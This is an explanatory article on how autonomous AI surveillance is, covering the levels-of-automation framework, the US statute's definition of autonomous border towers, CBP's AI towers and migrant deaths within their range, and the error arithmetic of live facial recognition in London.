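# Autonomy in surveillance systems: how close AI monitoring is to operating without human decision-makers

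## What it means for a surveillance system to be autonomous

Surveillance systems collect images and other signals from cameras, radars and similar sensors so that people can learn who or what is in a place. For most of their history, a person had to watch a screen. Software trained on large sets of example images to pick out people, vehicles and faces now does much of that work at borders, on city streets and from the air. It often finds and follows them with nobody watching the feed, but a person usually still decides what to do about the result, such as whether to question, arrest or fine someone.

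People call a whole surveillance system "autonomous" when it does only some of the work without humans. This tends to hide how the work is divided between people and machines, so the autonomy of each task has to be assessed separately first.

### One person past one camera

In a hypothetical case, a man called Tomas walks past a camera in a goods yard at two in the morning. The company that owns the yard has banned eleven people from the site and given the camera's software a watchlist of their faces to compare with the footage.

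The camera *senses* by turning light into a stream of uninterpreted images. The software *detects* that something is there because part of the image has changed or resembles shapes in its training images. It *classifies* the object by assigning it to a type, here a person rather than a fox or a van. It then tries to *identify* Tomas by converting his face into a string of numbers and comparing it with those for the eleven faces on the watchlist. The nearest belongs to a driver the company dismissed in the spring, and the resemblance is strong enough for the software to report a match. Meanwhile, it *tracks* Tomas by linking his position from one frame to the next, and turns the camera to keep him in view. Finally, it sends an *alert* to the night guard's phone with a picture and the driver's name.

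No human is involved until the phone buzzes. The guard then has to *decide* whether to ignore the alert, go and look, or ring the police. The picture is grainy and she isn't sure, so she *acts* by walking over and asking Tomas for his pass. He turns out to be an electrician on the night shift.

Real systems do not always follow this order. Many track before they identify, and some never identify anyone. Software can follow a figure across open country for an hour without establishing who it is. Border agencies and the companies that sell to them often write "identify" when they mean "classify", so a tower that has "identified" a person may only have distinguished a person from an animal. Here, identification always means establishing which particular person or vehicle it is.

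### False alerts, missed detections and thresholds

The guard's walk was wasted because of a false alert, one that misidentifies what the system detected. A missed detection is the opposite failure, in which somebody is there but the system sends no alert.

How often a face recognition system makes false matches, and how often it misses real ones, depends partly on a match threshold that someone chose beforehand. The software compares two faces, produces a similarity score, and reports a match if the score is above the threshold. Suppose a company wants its guard alerted if a dismissed driver returns, and Tomas, a different man, scores 0.66 against the driver's picture. A threshold of 0.64 would cause a false alert, while a threshold of 0.70 would prevent it. But the real driver, coming back in the rain with his hood up, might score only 0.68, and the higher threshold would miss him. Moving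 the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the company needs better light, a better camera or better software. Detection and classification involve the same tradeoff, since a system tuned to report every faint movement along a fence will also report many deer.

When few of the people who pass a camera are on a watchlist, most alerts can be false even if the software rarely makes a false match. For example, 10,000 people might pass a camera in a day, five of them on the watchlist. If the software correctly flags four of the five and wrongly matches one in every thousand of the others, operators receive about fourteen alerts, ten of them false. The vendor could truthfully advertise a false-match rate of 0.1 per cent, even though about seven in ten alerts are false. An accuracy figure for a surveillance system therefore means little unless one knows whether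 it is a share of everyone who passed or a share of the alerts.

A false alert is also easier to discover than a missed detection, because it goes to somebody's phone and that person may notice the mistake, as the guard did. Nobody learns of a missed detection unless a second camera or a witness happened to record the event, and a guard who only answers alerts has no way to make up for it.

### Levels of automation

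The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard *Automation* (2003) defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. This definition applies to each function separately, and a surveillance system has several.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, turned this into a scheme to help designers choose which functions to automate, and how far. They separated four kinds of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each has its own level of automation, so a system can be almost fully automatic in one and fully manual in another. In the goods yard, the system gathers information through its sensors and analyses it by detecting, classifying, identifying and tracking. It then sends the result as an alert to the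 guard, who chooses an action and carries it out.

The levels run from 1 to 10. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review of farm robots, applies the scale to choosing and acting, and describes the main levels. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 4 the machine suggests an action, and the human can choose another. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the machine's choice before it acts. At level 10 the machine decides and acts by itself.

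The yard's surveillance system could operate at any of these levels with the same camera. In the version described, the guard receives a finding and decides for herself what to do, so the choice of action is at level 1. If the alert recommended calling the police, the choice would be at level 4. If the system called the police itself unless she cancelled within thirty seconds, it would be at level 6, and if it called them immediately and she could not stop it, it would be at level 10. All four versions detect, classify, identify and track in the same way, so inspecting the image-analysis software alone would not reveal which version was in use.

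The step from level 1 to level 4 is smaller than the others, but it matters. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of people using a simulated aid for avoiding collisions at sea, distinguishes an aid that diagnoses the situation from one that also advises what to do about it, and counts advice as the higher degree of automation. A surveillance system that adds "send a patrol" to the diagnosis "person at the north fence" has already made part of the decision, even though a person still has to dispatch the patrol.

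Public debate more often uses a coarser vocabulary. A human is *in the loop* if a person must approve each action, *on the loop* if a person can watch and intervene, and *out of the loop* if no person has a part in the individual case. The guard who must press a button before the system rings the police is in the loop, and the guard who has thirty seconds to cancel the call is on the loop. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that oversees how European Union institutions handle personal data, defines human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. A guard who can see the call going out but cannot cancel it does not meet this definition.

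Phrases like "out of the loop" are incomplete until one specifies which loop. In the original yard, the guard is out of the loop for tracking but makes every decision about Tomas. "Out of the loop" means that nobody exercised judgement about this man on this night, even though people influenced the outcome earlier by picking the eleven faces and setting the threshold at 0.64.

Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to another researcher, Kaber, agreed with him that models of types and levels, such as this one, may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions can differ from what observers find in practice. This is a serious objection to using the levels to forecast how a guard will respond to the fortieth alert of the night. It matters much less if the levels only record who has which job, which is how they are best used here. But a system can then be classified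 as level 4 even if the person in it approves everything.

### The definition in section 90004

United States law now defines autonomy in surveillance. Section 90004 of the *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, which became law on 4 July 2025, gave US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) $6.168 billion for inspection equipment, aircraft, surveillance technology and other purposes. CBP cannot spend any of that money on surveillance towers along the southwest and northern borders unless it has tested and accepted them as delivering "autonomous capabilities". The funding also covers the maritime borders, where this restriction does not apply.

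The Act defines an autonomous system as one designed to use artificial intelligence or other algorithms to "detect, identify, classify, and track items of interest" accurately and in real time. This is meant to let the system make "operational adjustments without the active engagement of personnel or continuous human command or control". In June 2026 Congress attached the same condition and definition, word for word, to a further $3.45 billion in section 103 of the *Secure America Act* (Public Law 119-98).

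The definition covers the middle of the chain of steps. It lists detecting, identifying, classifying and tracking, but does not mention alerts. The Act does not define "identify". Because the word comes before "classify" and its object is "items of interest", it more probably has the loose sense common in the border security industry than the sense of establishing who a person is.

The Act does not define "operational adjustments". The natural reading is that the system can turn a camera towards a moving figure, zoom in and keep the figure in frame. In doing so, the system chooses and acts without anyone's approval, which is level 10 on the ten-point scale. But it decides only where the sensor points, and nothing about the person in the picture. The wording also allows a broader reading, in which launching a drone to follow the figure would count as an adjustment.

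The definition does not mention decisions to stop, arrest or penalize someone. The section sets the minimum a tower must meet before the agency can use this money to buy or deploy it. A tower that only detects, classifies, identifies and tracks can meet that minimum, so the Act does not require machines to make decisions about people. It also does not reserve those decisions for humans, so any rule that does must come from other law.

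Under the definition, the system must not need "continuous" control, but an officer can still check in from time to time or take over the camera when something interesting happens. The system must also work "accurately", though the section gives no error rate, threshold or test procedure. It leaves acceptance to CBP, which has since certified towers from General Dynamics Information Technology, according to *GDIT's autonomous surveillance towers attain CBP certification* in Intelligence Community News.

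### Nobody watching and nobody deciding

People confuse the claim that no operator is watching such a system's feed with the claim that no person decides what happens to whoever appears in it. The statute requires something close to the first but does not address the second.

Journalism about the border can blur the difference between automating detection and automating the decisions and arrests that follow. The Intercept's *Trump's Big Beautiful Gift to Anduril* described a border where computers increasingly do the work of "detecting and apprehending migrants". But its account of the towers, made by the defence company Anduril, supports only the claim about detection. Software scans the horizon so that no human has to monitor the sensors, while agents still make the apprehensions. The Markup's *The Future of Border Patrol* reported on plans that CBP presented to contractors in January 2024,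 and summed up their main goal as handing surveillance decision-making to AI. The documents it quotes say that operators "would need only to periodically monitor the system for accountability and compliance", and that one aim was to free more agents to go into the field and detain people. An analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Markup that the agency's slide shows a ground sensor alerting a tower, which identifies, classifies and tracks the target before the case goes to humans.

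Automating the watching in a surveillance system doesn't necessarily automate the decisions. The two are easy to confuse because one person at a screen could once do both, noticing a figure and radioing a patrol. The 2024 plans envisaged automating the watching and leaving the decisions to people. A system could also do the reverse, issuing fines that no one in the control room had considered, even while a roomful of people watched the live pictures.

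Someone watching the feed may notice what the software missed, while someone who only decides what to do about alerts may catch false ones but never hears about the person who set off no alert. Removing the watcher therefore removes a check on the software's misses, even when a human decides every case. It is unclear how much this matters, because human watchers miss things as well. CBP told the contractors that too many crossings went undetected because agents spent long shifts in front of computers, but the agency was explaining why it wanted to buy something, and The Markup's report gives no measured miss rate for either the agents or the machines.

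A claim that a person decides needs to specify which decision the person makes and whether it comes before the harm. The EDPS describes a system that picks out people for arrest and search, some of whom officers release after a human assessment. A person decides to release them, but only after they have been searched.

Autonomy also depends on what the human reviewer does. The EDPS rejects the assumption that a decision ceases to be automated once a human supervises it, and adopts the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that people make under the influence of a system's recommendations. Part of the difficulty is that checking a machine's finding is a different task from judging a case. Confirming that a photograph shows a person driving may take a moment, but judging whether the driver has committed an offence can take much longer. If an agency gives reviewers only enough time to check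 the photograph, no person judges whether there was an offence.

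## Border towers that detect, classify and follow people

The surveillance towers on the United States border with Mexico come close to what section 90004 describes. An autonomous tower can detect someone in open country, distinguish them from a cow, follow them and send an alert, with nobody watching the camera. A Border Patrol agent then decides what to do. The towers are easy to overlook. The Marshall Project (2026) described one near Redford, Texas, as a shiny pole on a hilltop, perhaps 30 feet high, with long-range video, thermal and infrared sensors.

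### From radar echo to alert

Suppose a woman crosses the border at night and walks through scrub 2.8 kilometres from a tower. A radar picks her up first. It sends out radio pulses and uses the timing and direction of the echoes to locate whatever reflected them. Rocks and bushes reflect the pulses too, but an echo from something moving towards or away from the tower comes back at a slightly different frequency, so software can filter out the stationary background. The system has now detected the woman, but only as a moving point on a map, which could equally be a deer.

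The tower then turns its camera to that point and zooms in. Privacy International's *Anduril surveillance towers line up along US-Mexico border*, which quotes the Guardian, says that the cameras on Anduril's towers pan through 360 degrees and can detect a human from 2.8 kilometres away. At that distance, a person 1.7 metres tall takes up about a thirtieth of a degree. If a camera recorded 1,080 rows of pixels, for example, the person would be about two pixels tall in a view 20 degrees high and about nineteen pixels tall in a view two degrees high. Nineteen pixels may be enough to make out a walking figure, but the zoomed-in camera would cover only a small part of the landscape. Radar can search the wider area, so the camera only has to zoom in where the radar has found movement.

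Next, a model trained on example images classifies the figure. Hilton Beckham, CBP's assistant commissioner for public affairs, says that the towers use AI to detect and classify people, vehicles and animals and to alert agents, according to *MIT Technology Review investigation finds over 1,050 migrant deaths* (2026), a news summary. This step largely determines whether anyone hears about the woman. The process continues if the model labels her a person, but probably ends if it labels her an animal, since a tower that reported every animal would be of little use.

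The software detects people but does not work out who they are. In Context's *Surveillance tech makes U.S.-Mexico border even deadlier*, a deputy chief of the Border Patrol in Arizona said the mission was to "detect, identify, and classify", but he was using "identify" loosely.

To track a person, the software predicts where they will be a moment later, looks for a figure there and links the two sightings. If the person walks behind a ridge, the software can keep predicting for a while and pick them up again on the far side. The longer they are out of sight, the less certain the link becomes, and the software may record them as a new track when they reappear. Anduril's software, called Lattice, combines data from separate sensors, so a second tower can continue a track that the first one started.

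Finally, the system sends an alert. *California Coastal Community Must Reject CBP's AI-Powered Surveillance Tower* (Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2026) quotes a CBP privacy analysis in which each event comes up for "further investigation or dismissal based on activity occurring". An agent has to judge whether the figure is a rancher, a hiker or someone crossing illegally, and then whether anyone is available to respond. The choice of response is still at level 1 on the ten-level scale, but the system does everything before it without a person, including deciding which figures warrant an alert.

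### Processing on the tower

Early versions of this "virtual wall" relied largely on people monitoring cameras (The Intercept, 2023), and part of the network still does. On the border with Canada, specialists watch video feeds from camera towers, and CBP has had difficulty staffing the job, according to *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Each new camera adds more video that someone has to watch, including overnight.

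A tower that runs the model itself does not need to send out all its video. Compressed high-definition video at four megabits per second, an ordinary rate, comes to about 43 gigabytes a day. An alert with a still picture and a map position might take up 200 kilobytes, so a hundred alerts a day would come to 20 megabytes, about one two-thousandth as much. A hilltop tower with no cable can therefore send alerts over a radio or satellite link that is too slow for continuous video. An agent can still request live video, but only for the minutes when something is happening.

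The reduction in data also reduces the need for staff. ExecutiveBiz's *CBP Buys Over 200 Anduril Extended Range Sentry Towers in $363M Deal* repeats Anduril's argument that, because the towers detect people around the clock, agents can stop looking for crossings and do work that uses their law enforcement training. Operators still extend the towers' range. According to the same article, Anduril's newest tower, which is 80 feet tall, detects, classifies and tracks objects beyond 5 miles by itself and out to 7.5 miles with an operator involved. Extending the range from 5 to 7.5 miles multiplies the area covered by 2.25, if nothing blocks the view. The article does not explain what the operator does, but the most likely explanation is that people can still interpret distant images that the software can no longer classify reliably.

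If the software on the tower mistakes a group of people for animals, the tower doesn't send pictures of them to the control room, so nobody there can notice the mistake. It is also hard to find later, because CBP keeps footage only if something triggers an internal investigation, according to *MIT Technology Review Investigation Maps Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026). Yet the privacy analysis that EFF quotes says that training data "should not be deleted", so CBP may keep pictures that help to train the software for longer than pictures that would reveal what it missed.

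### How many of the towers are autonomous

In its 2026 assessment of major purchases by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CBP's parent department, GAO puts the number of towers now in the field at 803 on one page and 830 on the next. The lower figure is probably right, because CBP officials told GAO that they would add 1,497 new towers to the 803 already standing, which adds up to exactly the 2,300 they plan to have by March 2034. The 830 looks like 803 with two digits reversed, but press accounts such as Reason's *Homeland Security Is Spending $1 Billion on 'Autonomous' Border Surveillance Towers* (2026) have since repeated it.

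Many of these towers are not autonomous. The 803 come from four older programmes that CBP merged in 2022, and only one of them, Anduril's Autonomous Surveillance Towers, had autonomy from the start. In June 2026 Defense Daily's *CBP Awards Anduril $363 Million For Extended Range Surveillance Towers* reported that more than 350 of Anduril's standard AI towers were in use, and the New York Times reported roughly the same number in October. That leaves about 450 others, but somewhat fewer than 450 lack autonomy, because CBP has begun to refit these towers with new radars, cameras and power equipment and has received more than 40 of Anduril's long-range model.

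A purchasing notice allows a second estimate of how many towers lacked autonomy. DHS's *Consolidated Towers and Surveillance Equipment Delivery Order 2* (February 2026) announced that CBP would buy about 542 new towers and fit about 348 existing ones with new sensors and other equipment. If those 348 were the ones still without autonomy, then between two-fifths and a little over half of the towers in the field in early 2026 depended on a person to find things in the picture. Statements about "the AI towers on the border" that use the larger total overstate how far automation has gone.

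CBP officials told GAO that all 2,300 towers would require autonomy. That goes beyond the statute, whose condition covers only the southwest and northern borders. The officials said that the 1,497 new towers would stand in coastal and maritime areas, so press reports that CBP is tripling its towers along the Mexican border are probably wrong about where most of the increase will be.

The cost is also uncertain. CBP expects roughly $1 billion for towers from the 2025 Act, the figure usually cited, but that has to pay for upgrades as well as new towers. Anduril's December 2025 contract is worth $363 million for more than 200 long-range towers, or up to $1.8 million each. At that price, 1,497 long-range towers would cost about $2.7 billion. Other suppliers may charge less, and Anduril's price may include services, but $1 billion seems likely to cover only part of the plan. CBP officials said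 deployments were fully funded through fiscal 2028, although they would need more money than currently planned to maintain the towers.

The merged tower programme has operated since 2022 without ever having an approved baseline, the document that sets a programme's cost, schedule and performance requirements, so GAO cannot say whether it is over budget. CBP officials blamed fluctuating funds and instructions to buy Anduril's towers in particular, which kept changing the cost and schedule. They have proposed a simpler baseline that would omit the analysis of whether the department can afford the programme. HSToday's *DHS Acquisition Costs Rise by $11.4B as Programs Adapt to Changing Conditions* reports that in October 2025 DHS dissolved a key office that oversaw its purchases.

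### The autonomy test

When Congress made autonomy a condition of the funding in July 2025, only Anduril could meet it immediately, according to The Intercept. But in April 2026, CBP commissioner Rodney Scott told a budget hearing that four vendors had "passed the autonomy test" and that a second round would follow in a month or two, according to FedScoop's *DHS moves forward on autonomous surveillance towers at the border*.

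Scott did not name the four in the remarks that FedScoop quotes. They are probably Anduril and three companies that have held tower contracts since September 2023. Defense Daily's *CBP Awards New Surveillance Tower Contracts To ATSC, GD, Elbit* lists the three as Advanced Technology Systems Company, General Dynamics and Elbit America, whose first awards totaled about $68 million. The three companies share a 14-year contract worth up to $1.8 billion, according to Government Technology (2026). Competition may lower prices, but with several suppliers, towers with different software, trained on different pictures, will send alerts to the same agents.

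Scott said that outside validators and agents took part in the testing, so CBP is not relying only on the vendors' word. But FedScoop did not report what a tower had to do to pass, on what terrain and in what weather, or how many people it could miss. The statute requires accuracy but does not define it. The test conditions matter because detecting volunteers on a flat range in daylight would be weak evidence of how well a tower detects people in a ravine in August.

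The programme also has three performance requirements, which GAO lists as detection, availability and data transmission. The older towers have met all three, but testing of future towers against them had not begun when GAO gathered its information. This is consistent with Scott's statement, because a vendor can show that its software works by itself before anyone has tested the finished towers in service. Classification, the step at which agents say some of the worst errors occur, is not one of the three headings, although the full requirements may cover it under detection.

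The system for displaying the towers' alerts is also unfinished. CBP had planned a separate system, the Common Operating Picture, to combine data from all its sensors and classify what they detect. It received no money in fiscal 2024 or 2025, and CBP officials described it as effectively on pause. Some sites use Anduril's Lattice in the meantime, and the officials were optimistic that it would work as a substitute. Until the towers share a system, an agent may have to follow one person across several vendors' displays.

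### Deaths within range of the towers

José Morales Bernal crossed into southern New Mexico on 8 April 2024, the day before his 32nd birthday. He walked within range of three newly installed Anduril towers, which should have set off a chain of alerts and human responses, O'Donnell and Guo (2026) write in *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance*. Instead, workers at a nearby landfill noticed him. Hours later they found him lying motionless on the sand and called the Border Patrol, according to VirasoroVirtual's *Torres de vigilancia con IA en la frontera de EE.UU* (2026), a Spanish-language account of the same investigation. When agents arrived 45 minutes later, he was already dead. An autopsy found that he died of environmental exposure. The nearest tower was 360 metres away according to the Spanish account and 360 feet away according to an English one, both far inside the advertised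 range. Another 18 people died that year within range of the same three towers.

O'Donnell and Guo reported for MIT Technology Review, which worked with the Times of San Diego for 15 months to find out how common such cases were. *MIT Technology Review Investigation Maps Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* describes how they compared nearly 4,000 places where people had found human remains with the positions of nearly 600 towers. Records for Arizona, California, New Mexico and two Texas counties came mostly from the humanitarian groups Humane Borders and No More Deaths. The rest of Texas had no shared database, so the reporters asked the sheriffs of 17 counties for their files and received usable ones from 14, more than 4,000 pages in all. They left out deaths if the records did not give a precise enough location.

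The reporters took the tower positions from a map that the Electronic Frontier Foundation maintains and checked them against satellite images. They could count a death against a tower only if the tower was already standing, so they spent months looking for the first image in which each tower appeared. To estimate when each person died, they asked the head of the medical examiner's office in Pima County, Arizona, how to turn descriptions of a body and its surroundings into a rough date. Finally, they used terrain maps to estimate whether hills had blocked the tower's view.

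They found more than 1,050 people who had died within the advertised range of a tower between 2015 and early 2026, about a quarter of all the deaths they analysed. More than 110 of these people died near Anduril's autonomous towers from 2021 onwards. Because of hills, some towers can see only a tenth of the area they supposedly cover, but most of the deaths were outside the blind spots. One of the dead was a 24-year-old woman who died near an Anduril tower that, according to the terrain analysis, should have had a clear view of the spot. Her body lay there for weeks until agents on patrol found it.

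The smaller number near Anduril's towers is not evidence that autonomous towers work better or worse than older ones. Anduril had five test towers in 2019 and installed its 300th in late 2024, so most of its towers stood for only part of the eleven years. A fair comparison would require knowing how many people walked past each kind of tower for each year it stood, and nobody has that number.

In *MIT Technology Review investigation finds over 1,050 migrant deaths*, some current and former agents and officials described algorithms that classed groups of people as cattle, and towers that failed to capture crossings. Others said that agents were stretched too thin to answer the alerts they did receive. The confusion with cattle is easy to understand, because at long range, people walking close together at night can merge into one warm shape that is wider than it is tall, and a few rows of pixels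 give the model little else to go on.

Fixing both problems at once is hard. A lower threshold for reporting a group as human would catch more of the people the software now mistakes for cattle, but it would also send more alerts about actual cattle to agents who already leave some alerts unanswered. Better cameras or training images could reduce mistakes, and more agents could answer more alerts, but both cost money that the towers are supposed to save.

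### What the deaths do and do not establish

Several different failures could explain a death within range of a tower. The tower may have been out of order that night. Its radar may have missed the person, or its model may have classified the person as an animal. It may have tracked the person correctly and then lost them behind a hill. An agent may have dismissed the alert, left it because nobody was free, or gone out and failed to find anyone in the dark. Only some of these are faults in the AI, and records of where people died don't show which failure occurred.

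The reporters acknowledge this. They say the fundamental question in each case is whether the government saw the person and did not intercept them, or never saw them at all. They call it all but impossible to answer from outside, because the Border Patrol does not disclose which alerts came in around the time of a death. The investigation establishes that many people have died in areas the towers were supposed to cover, but it does not give the software's rate of missed detections, which limits what it shows about autonomy.

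The count of 1,050 deaths could be too low or too high. Government records suggest that about 800 towers are standing, but the map includes only about 600, so the analysis leaves out deaths near the other 200. *MIT Technology Review Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026) calls the total an undercount for this reason and because the reporters' installation dates are inexact. The count could be too high because it relies on the towers' advertised range, and some of the people counted died where a hill hid them. Dates of death are also rough estimates, so the count could include people who died before the nearby tower was installed.

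The one-quarter share is also hard to interpret without knowing what proportion of all crossers walked within range of a tower. If half did, but only a quarter of the deaths occurred there, the towers might be saving lives. If only a tenth did, a quarter of the deaths would suggest that those areas were unusually deadly, perhaps because CBP puts towers on the busiest and harshest routes. The investigation cannot establish which is true, because nobody counts the people who cross unseen.

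The towers may also be poorly suited to rescue. Radar that searches for movement is good at finding people who are walking but poor at finding those who have collapsed. The model classifies detections as people, vehicles or animals, so it puts a person dying of heat in the same class as a person resting. This might explain how a body can lie in plain view of a tower for weeks, but it does not explain why nobody responded while the person was still walking.

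An alert can also lead to an arrest after a delay that would be too long for a rescue. Agents told Context that they have about three days to catch someone before the person disappears into the wider population, whereas the landfill workers found Morales dying hours after they first saw him. Marketplace's *Flaws in AI-powered surveillance tech are costing lives at the southern border* (2026) notes that officials have promoted the towers partly as a way to bring help to migrants in distress. It is therefore fair to judge the towers partly on whether they do so.

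Anduril replied that CBP operates the towers after delivery, and that an incident near a tower does not mean the tower missed a detection. It also said that a tower's real range depends on terrain, obstacles and limits that CBP sets to protect privacy. VirasoroVirtual says the company also disputed the accuracy of some of the reporters' data without specifying which. Anduril is right about missed detections, but if a tower did detect someone who then died, agents either did not answer the alert or responded too late. The system of tower and agents still failed in that case, even if the fault was CBP's rather than Anduril's.

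Replying for CBP, Beckham said the agency evaluates the technology on detection, response coordination, agent safety and mission outcomes. Those would be the right things to measure, but the published summary of the reply gives no results for any of them. The agency does not formally investigate whether its surveillance should have detected someone who died. Officials who oversaw border security under the last four presidential administrations told the reporters they believed deaths near the towers were rare or did not happen, but none could cite a government analysis.

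CBP could settle much of this from its own records by checking, for each death near a tower, whether the tower was working, whether it recorded a track and what happened to any alert. The reporters call for such an audit, and their sources say CBP has been able to do one since at least 2015 but never has. It would first need better records of the deaths. Earlier GAO work found many cases missing, and a 2026 GAO report on efforts to rescue migrants found that the Border Patrol still records deaths with the same practices and systems as in April 2025.

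The investigation has already led to a proposal in Congress to end the programme. Delia Ramirez, a Democrat from Illinois, cited the deaths when she announced the bill, according to *Illinois Democrat to Introduce Bill Ending Southern Border Surveillance Tower Program* (2026). She said that the towers simply do not work. The evidence does not quite support this, because it covers only people the system failed, not those it found in time. The bill is unlikely to pass, as even some Democrats would rather reform the department than dismantle it.

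### Whether towers lead to more apprehensions

CBP buys towers mainly to catch people who cross illegally, but the number of apprehensions is an unreliable measure of success because it also depends on how many people cross. It can fall even if a tower works, or rise even if the tower does nothing. Suppose 100 people a month cross a stretch of border and agents catch 40 of them. After a tower goes up, only 60 cross there and agents catch 36. Apprehensions have fallen, although the chance of being caught has risen from 40 to 60 per cent. Whether this is a success for the border as a whole depends on whether the 40 people who no longer cross there stayed at home or crossed elsewhere, perhaps ten miles further east.

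People who cross undetected do not appear in the figures, and a new tower can raise the number of known crossings even if the actual number stays the same. Anduril's statement that its towers have logged hundreds of thousands of crossings shows that they detect a lot, but not what difference they made. Measuring that would require the number of crossings the towers missed and the number that agents would have noticed without them.

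Border-wide trends are also hard to interpret. On the border with Canada, apprehensions more than tripled between fiscal 2019 and 2024, and GAO reports that CBP increased its surveillance technology there in the same period. But more people may have been trying to cross, which would have raised apprehensions even without the added technology.

The little official evaluation that exists covers much older equipment. According to EFF's history of the programmes, the DHS inspector general examined a network of cameras and sensors dating from 1997 and concluded that it had "yielded few" apprehensions. People had to watch those cameras, so the finding is weak evidence about towers that detect people automatically. It is better evidence about what happens after detection, since agents still have to reach the person in time.

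Dave Maass, who directs investigations at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Reason that studies have never shown that the towers deter illegal crossings or improve agents' knowledge of what is happening. Maass is a long-standing critic of the programme, and a lack of proof that the towers work is weaker than proof that they fail. But his claim is consistent with other findings about CBP's own records. *A 10 Million Scarecrow* (2021) reported that after 15 years the agency had not worked out how to measure success, and MIT Technology Review found five years later that DHS still tracked no such measure. These findings conflict with Beckham's statement that CBP evaluates mission outcomes, unless it does so without keeping figures.

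Researchers know somewhat more about where people go to avoid the towers. The Conversation cites research on the location of human remains, which found that towers had pushed migrants onto more remote and more lethal routes, beyond the towers' visual range. This is compatible with the 1,050 deaths within range, because a tower can push some people into more dangerous terrain while failing to detect others who pass in front of it. About three-quarters of the deaths in the newer data occurred outside the range of any tower on the map. If displacement is common, a drop in crossings near a tower partly reflects people taking longer routes.

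CBP could learn much more from the about 1,500 towers it plans to build over eight years if it chose at random which of several similar sites got a tower first, then compared those sites with the ones still waiting. It could measure how many people each tower misses by having testers walk set routes at known times, by day and by night, alone and in groups. The agency would also have to publish how many alerts agents answered and how long they took to arrive, because even a tower that detects everyone will not raise apprehensions if no agent is free to respond.

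## Facial recognition on live cameras

The border towers classify people but do not identify them. Live facial recognition tries to identify people by comparing their faces with a watchlist as they pass a camera. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) now uses it about once a day on average, and Hong Kong's police switched it on across a citywide camera network in November 2026. As on the border, the software does everything up to the alert by itself. But an alert that someone matches a particular wanted person can send an officer towards them within seconds, so a mistake can affect them quickly.

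### From a face to an alert

Suppose a court has issued a warrant for a woman called Dana, and the police have put her custody photograph on the day's watchlist. Before the cameras go on, a neural network converts each photograph on the list into a *template*, a list of numbers that describes the face. Its developers trained the network on photographs of known people, adjusting it until two pictures of the same person gave similar templates and pictures of different people gave dissimilar ones. A modern network learns during training which features to use, and most of the numbers in a template have no simple description. South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* explains the technology in terms of features such as the distance between the eyes and nose, which is roughly how early systems measured faces.

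When Dana walks past, the software finds her face, straightens it, and converts it into a template with the same network. It then compares this template with every template on the watchlist. A common method is to multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. If every template is first scaled to length 1, identical templates score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0.

Real templates have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the method. If Dana's custody photograph gives (0.8, 0.6, 0) and her face in the street gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), the score is (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.6 × 0.8) + (0 × 0) = 0.96. A stranger whose face gives (0, 0.6, 0.8) scores 0.36 against the same photograph. At the Met's threshold of 0.64, the software sends an alert about Dana but not about the stranger. A score of 0.64 does not mean a 64 per cent chance that two faces belong to the same person.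 The Met uses NeoFace, made by the Japanese company NEC, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*.

Officers get involved only after the software issues an alert. LBC's *‘Incredible’ pilot of fixed facial recognition cameras leads to arrest of woman* reports that the Met tells officers to verify a match before they intervene. They can compare the camera image with the watchlist photo, decide whether to approach, and ask the person who they are. No person could take over the software's matching, because with 3,000 passers-by an hour and 18,000 faces on the watchlist, typical numbers for London, it makes 54 million comparisons an hour.

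Live facial recognition software processes everyone's face, because it has to make a template of each face and compare it with the watchlist to find out whether there is a match. It then deletes the faces that do not match. *The evolution of surveillance technology* (Walker, 2025) quotes Fraser Sampson, a former UK surveillance camera commissioner who is now a director of a company that sells facial recognition to shops. Sampson compares the method to spearfishing and says that the cameras do not see bystanders who are not on the watchlist, but this is true only of the alerts.

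### How a rare error can make up half the alerts

In the earlier example of 10,000 passers-by, most alerts were false even though the software rarely made a false match. This can happen even with a tenth of that false-match rate. Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera and 10 of them are on the watchlist. If the system catches 9 of the 10 and raises a false alert for 1 in 10,000 of the others, it produces 9 correct alerts and about 10 false ones.

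The same calculation works for any crowd. If *p* is the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, *c* the share of those whom the system catches, and *f* the share of everyone else whom it wrongly flags, then

share of alerts that are right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose 10 of 100,000 people passing a camera are on the watchlist, and the software flags 90 per cent of them and 0.01 per cent of everyone else. It would raise 9 correct alerts and about 10 false ones, so about 47 per cent of its alerts would be right. If 100 of the 100,000 were on the list, the same software at the same threshold would raise 90 correct alerts and about 10 false ones, and 90 per cent would be right. An officer therefore has more reason to trust an alert in a place where a larger share of the people passing are on the list.

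Moving the threshold changes *c* and *f* together. The table illustrates the typical pattern with invented numbers for the original crowd of 100,000.

| Threshold | Caught, of 10 | Missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 10 | 0 | 50 | 17% |
| Original | 9 | 1 | 10 | 47% |
| Higher | 7 | 3 | 1 | 88% |

Lowering the threshold finds one more wanted person but produces 40 more false alerts. Raising it prevents nine false alerts but misses two more wanted people. The lower setting might be worth it if the police are looking for a missing child and a mistake only means that an officer politely asks a stranger one question. It is much harder to justify if officers respond to each alert by handcuffing someone.

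British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations in 18 deployments between February and July 2026 and received a single alert, which was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The false alert rate was at most 1 in 500,000 faces, even though 100% of alerts were wrong, but one alert is too few to say much about the software. It matters more that the trial cost over £320,000 and found nobody on the watchlist. Either hardly any of those people used the stations or the cameras missed them, and we can't tell which from the number of alerts.

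### What the London log records

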